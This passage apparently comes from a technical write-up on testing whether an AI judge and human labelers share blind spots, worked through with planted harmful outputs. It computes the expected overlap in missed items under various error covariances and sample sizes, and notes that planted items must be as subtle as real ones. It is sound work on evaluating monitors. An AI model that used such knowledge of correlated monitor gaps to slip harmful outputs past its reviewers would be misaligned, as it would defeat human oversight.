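The number of planted items needed depends on how much overlap would matter. Suppose people and the judge each miss 10% of 400 planted harmful outputs. If their errors were independent, both would miss about four of the same outputs. With the covariance of 0.05 from earlier examples, both would miss about 24, which is easy to distinguish from four.

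A covariance of only 0.0088 between the judge's errors and the human labelers' errors was enough to cancel the downward bias in the judge's sensitivity in the half-harmful sample. At that level, they would share seven or eight misses out of 400 planted harmful outputs, compared with four if their errors were independent, and the difference could easily be chance. With 2,000 planted outputs, they would share about 38 misses rather than 20, a much clearer difference. The planted outputs also have to be as subtle as real ones. If they are too blatant, both people and the judge will catch nearly all of them, and the test will show little overlap even if the two share many errors on real outputs.
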